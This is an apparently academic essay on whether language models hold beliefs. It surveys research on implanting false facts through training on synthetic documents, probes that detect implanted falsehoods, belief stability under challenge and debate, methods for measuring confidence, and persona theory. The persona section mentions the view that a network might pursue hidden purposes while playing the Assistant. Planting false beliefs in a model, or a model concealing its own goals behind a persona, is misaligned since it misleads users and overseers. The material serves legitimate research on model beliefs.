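### Implanting false facts

Researchers can also give a model a new "fact" and test whether the model treats it like the rest of what it has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, making targeted edits to the model's weights, and training the model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that an AI had written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

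Someone who believed the claim about cakes would rely on it even when nobody had mentioned it. To test whether the model did this, the researchers asked it for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Claims from prompts and from documents influenced such answers, but the targeted edits mostly did not. The researchers also challenged the claims, either by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, or by having another model argue against the claim for four rounds. The model often abandoned claims from the prompt but kept most claims from documents, and it sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a different model that reasons before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

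Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false law, it correctly identified the law as the error. Schwitzgebel would probably call this a borderline case of belief.

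An ordinary truth probe classified most of the claims as true, whether they came from documents or only from a prompt. The model often abandoned the claims from prompts when challenged, so this kind of probe can't distinguish a firm belief from a claim the model accepts only provisionally. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a smaller model to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented events from after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on traces of that difference.

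### How stable the states are

People usually believe today what they believed yesterday. Herrmann and Levinstein chose not to make stability a condition, because they thought the methods for studying it were too undeveloped. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad have since proposed a measure, based on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a stable belief remains probable on the supposition of anything else that the believer doesn't reject. For a belief B, they define

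γ(B) = (number of statements x for which Pr(B | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x stands for each of the other statements on the same subject that the probe classifies as true or as neither true nor false, and t is the lowest probability of truth that any of the model's beliefs has. The estimate of Pr(B | x) comes from applying a probe to the model's activations on the sentence "Given x, B". Suppose t is 0.6, and the belief that Oslo is in Norway gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 given four other statements. Its stability is 3/4, because three of the four probabilities are above 0.6.

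The tests covered 12 models from four families, released between early 2024 and early 2025. The median model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what medicines treat, and 0.74 for definitions of words. So in a typical model, about 29% of the other medical statements were enough to push an average medical belief below the threshold. Most of them should have made no difference, since learning that one drug treats insomnia is no reason to doubt that another treats infections. However, a second way of estimating the probabilities gave scores much closer to 1, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact values.

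A belief's stability depends on more than the model's confidence in it. A belief's probability on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, and different models tended to have the same unexpectedly fragile beliefs. The researchers also paired beliefs of equal probability and had a simulated user challenge the model's answer three times. On average, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, and only 11 of the 30 were clearly distinguishable from zero.

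In an earlier experiment, reported in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed 100 statements before a question about a plain fact. Some lists came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". After reading about invented cities, a typical model among the 21 tested stopped accepting 51–53% of the true statements about real cities that it had previously accepted. With fictional cities, the figure was only 17–27%. The statements that models stopped accepting were often obscure or ambiguous, such as that Lima is a city in Ohio.

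The corresponding figures for probes were tiny, below 2% for cities, but they came from a different kind of test. The researchers only relabelled the strange statements as true and retrained the probe, without having the models read those statements before the facts. The low figures therefore show that real and invented cities are easy to separate in the activations. They don't show whether a model goes on believing the facts when it reads the strange statements and its answers change.

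The largest shifts come from conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and whether to grant risky requests, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 24.9%. When the other model set out to persuade GPT-5 with information, the shift rose to 72.7%. Reading long political texts from the opposing side shifted Grok 4's stated beliefs on political questions by 27.2%.

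The models' choices of action also changed, but not always by the same amount as their stated beliefs. In the debates, Claude's choices shifted by 40.0%, much more than its stated beliefs did, while GPT-5's shifted by 40.6%, less than its stated beliefs did. These studies concern contested moral and political questions, on which a thoughtful person might also change her mind after ten rounds of argument. They don't show that GPT-5's beliefs about geography would shift as much.

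### Measuring a model's confidence

Researchers often say how confident a model is in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) take such statements literally, as claims about the model's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition such as that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. They find it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they doubt that the usual methods measure them.

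The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. But a model that says "75%" has sampled that number from a probability distribution and could have given another. This makes a single report a noisy measurement, and averaging many reports would help. Keeling and Street accept that people's reports may vary around their real credence in the same way. A more serious worry is that models learn to talk about confidence by imitating people. A model could be right about 80% of the time when it says "80%" merely because it imitates someone whose reports are that accurate.

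Another method is to ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. If 95 are "David Fincher", the credence is supposedly 0.95. But the count depends on a setting called temperature, T, which the user chooses. The network gives each token k a score x_k, and the token's probability is

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

Suppose only "yes" and "no" are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The probability of "yes" is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and 0.62 at 2. The model's credence presumably doesn't change when a user adjusts the temperature. Keeling and Street think the best solution is to use the temperature from training, usually 1, and to let the model draw from all the tokens. They still see no reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. It generally doesn't in people. Someone who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will name him every time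 they are asked, not seven times out of ten.

The last method skips the sampling and reads the probability of "yes" directly. But credences concern propositions, and these probabilities concern tokens. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, and some of the probability goes to irrelevant words. One could add up all the ways of saying yes and divide by the total for yes and no:

credence = P(yes words) / [P(yes words) + P(no words)]

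This leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition. It is unclear how to combine a probability of 70% for "yes" with one of 12% for "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, and there is no reason to treat any one wording as the right one.

A truth probe avoids these problems, but the probabilities it produces may not be the model's own. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing everything his uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views, but the uncle doesn't believe them and would never buy shares based on them. Training similarly rewards a probe for accurate probabilities, regardless of what the model does with the information. Only evidence that the model uses these probabilities could show that they are its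 own.

Economists can pay people in a way that encourages them to report their real credences. Suppose someone reports a credence x in rain and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real credence is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents for reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents for reporting 1. The honest report has the highest expected payment. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Developers could use the same formula as a reward in training, but they might get a model that reports well-calibrated numbers without having any credences.

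### Inconsistent people

One could reply that people are inconsistent and suggestible too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that beliefs be perfectly coherent. Psychologists have found that people's choices change with the wording of a question, and Geng and colleagues note that what people say and do may not match what they believe, for example because they want to make a good impression. Some apparent irrationality may be reasonable, in people and in models. Economists have suggested that people in such experiments take the wording as a hint about the situation. A model that has just read 100 statements about invented cities may be doing something similar when it answers that a true statement about a real city is "neither true nor false".

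The comparison is weaker for plain facts, since few people would stop accepting that Surat is in India after reading a list of made-up towns. It also fails once a conversation ends. A person who changes her mind in a debate usually keeps the new opinion, and may have to explain it to friends who remember the old one. A model without a lasting memory starts each conversation from the same state, and it can hold opposite views in two simultaneous conversations without either view affecting the other.

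The comparison doesn't excuse the early truth probes either. Their errors with "not" were errors in reading the model, just as a brain scanner that confused "It is raining" with "It isn't raining" would probably be at fault rather than the patient. These errors don't show how consistent the model itself is.

### The network or the character

All these tests assume that there is one believer to test, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to question. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a network to write in the voices of many different characters, because predicting what people say requires tracking what they think and want. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mainly talk to. In one of their examples, a network continues a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that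 he wants the same job. The continuation makes sense only if the network keeps track of David's and Linda's beliefs separately. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to speak of the beliefs of David, Linda or the Assistant, but are more wary of ascribing beliefs to the network.

Marks and colleagues cite a result that shows how the network could differ from the Assistant, the character it produces. After training to use old-fashioned names for birds, a model also stated that the United States has 38 states. In their view, the training made the Assistant more like someone living in the 19th century. The network may still contain the information that there are 50 states and be producing what such a person would say. However, they also describe the change as a rise in the network's *credence* that the Assistant belongs to the 19th century. If they mean that literally, they are saying that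 the network has beliefs too, at least about its characters.

They also describe two opposing views of how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. On the first, which people illustrate with a masked monster called a shoggoth, the network has its own purposes and plays the Assistant only to serve them, so what the Assistant says would be poor evidence of what the network believes. On the second, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is like a person inside it. The network then has no purposes beyond working out what would plausibly come next, so the Assistant's beliefs would explain most of what users see. Anthropic says in *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the idea, that it is confident characters are an important part of the explanation but less sure they are all of it.

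This distinction affects how to interpret the studies of stability. When GPT-5 changes its position in a debate, its weights stay the same, so perhaps only the character in that conversation has changed its mind. The same may be true when a model accepts a claim from a prompt and drops it under pressure. Training on documents seems to change more than the character in one conversation. Slocum and colleagues' model learned a claim about hot ovens from articles and textbooks, not from anything the Assistant had said, and the Assistant then relied on that claim in its code and arguments.

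Researchers could test how deeply a model holds the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F by asking it to write as other characters, including a baker who insists on 350°F and a liar who wants to ruin someone's cake. If the claim belongs to the network, its internal state should still mark 450°F as correct while the baker argues against it, and the liar should recommend some other temperature. If the mark changes with each speaker, it represents what that character believes.
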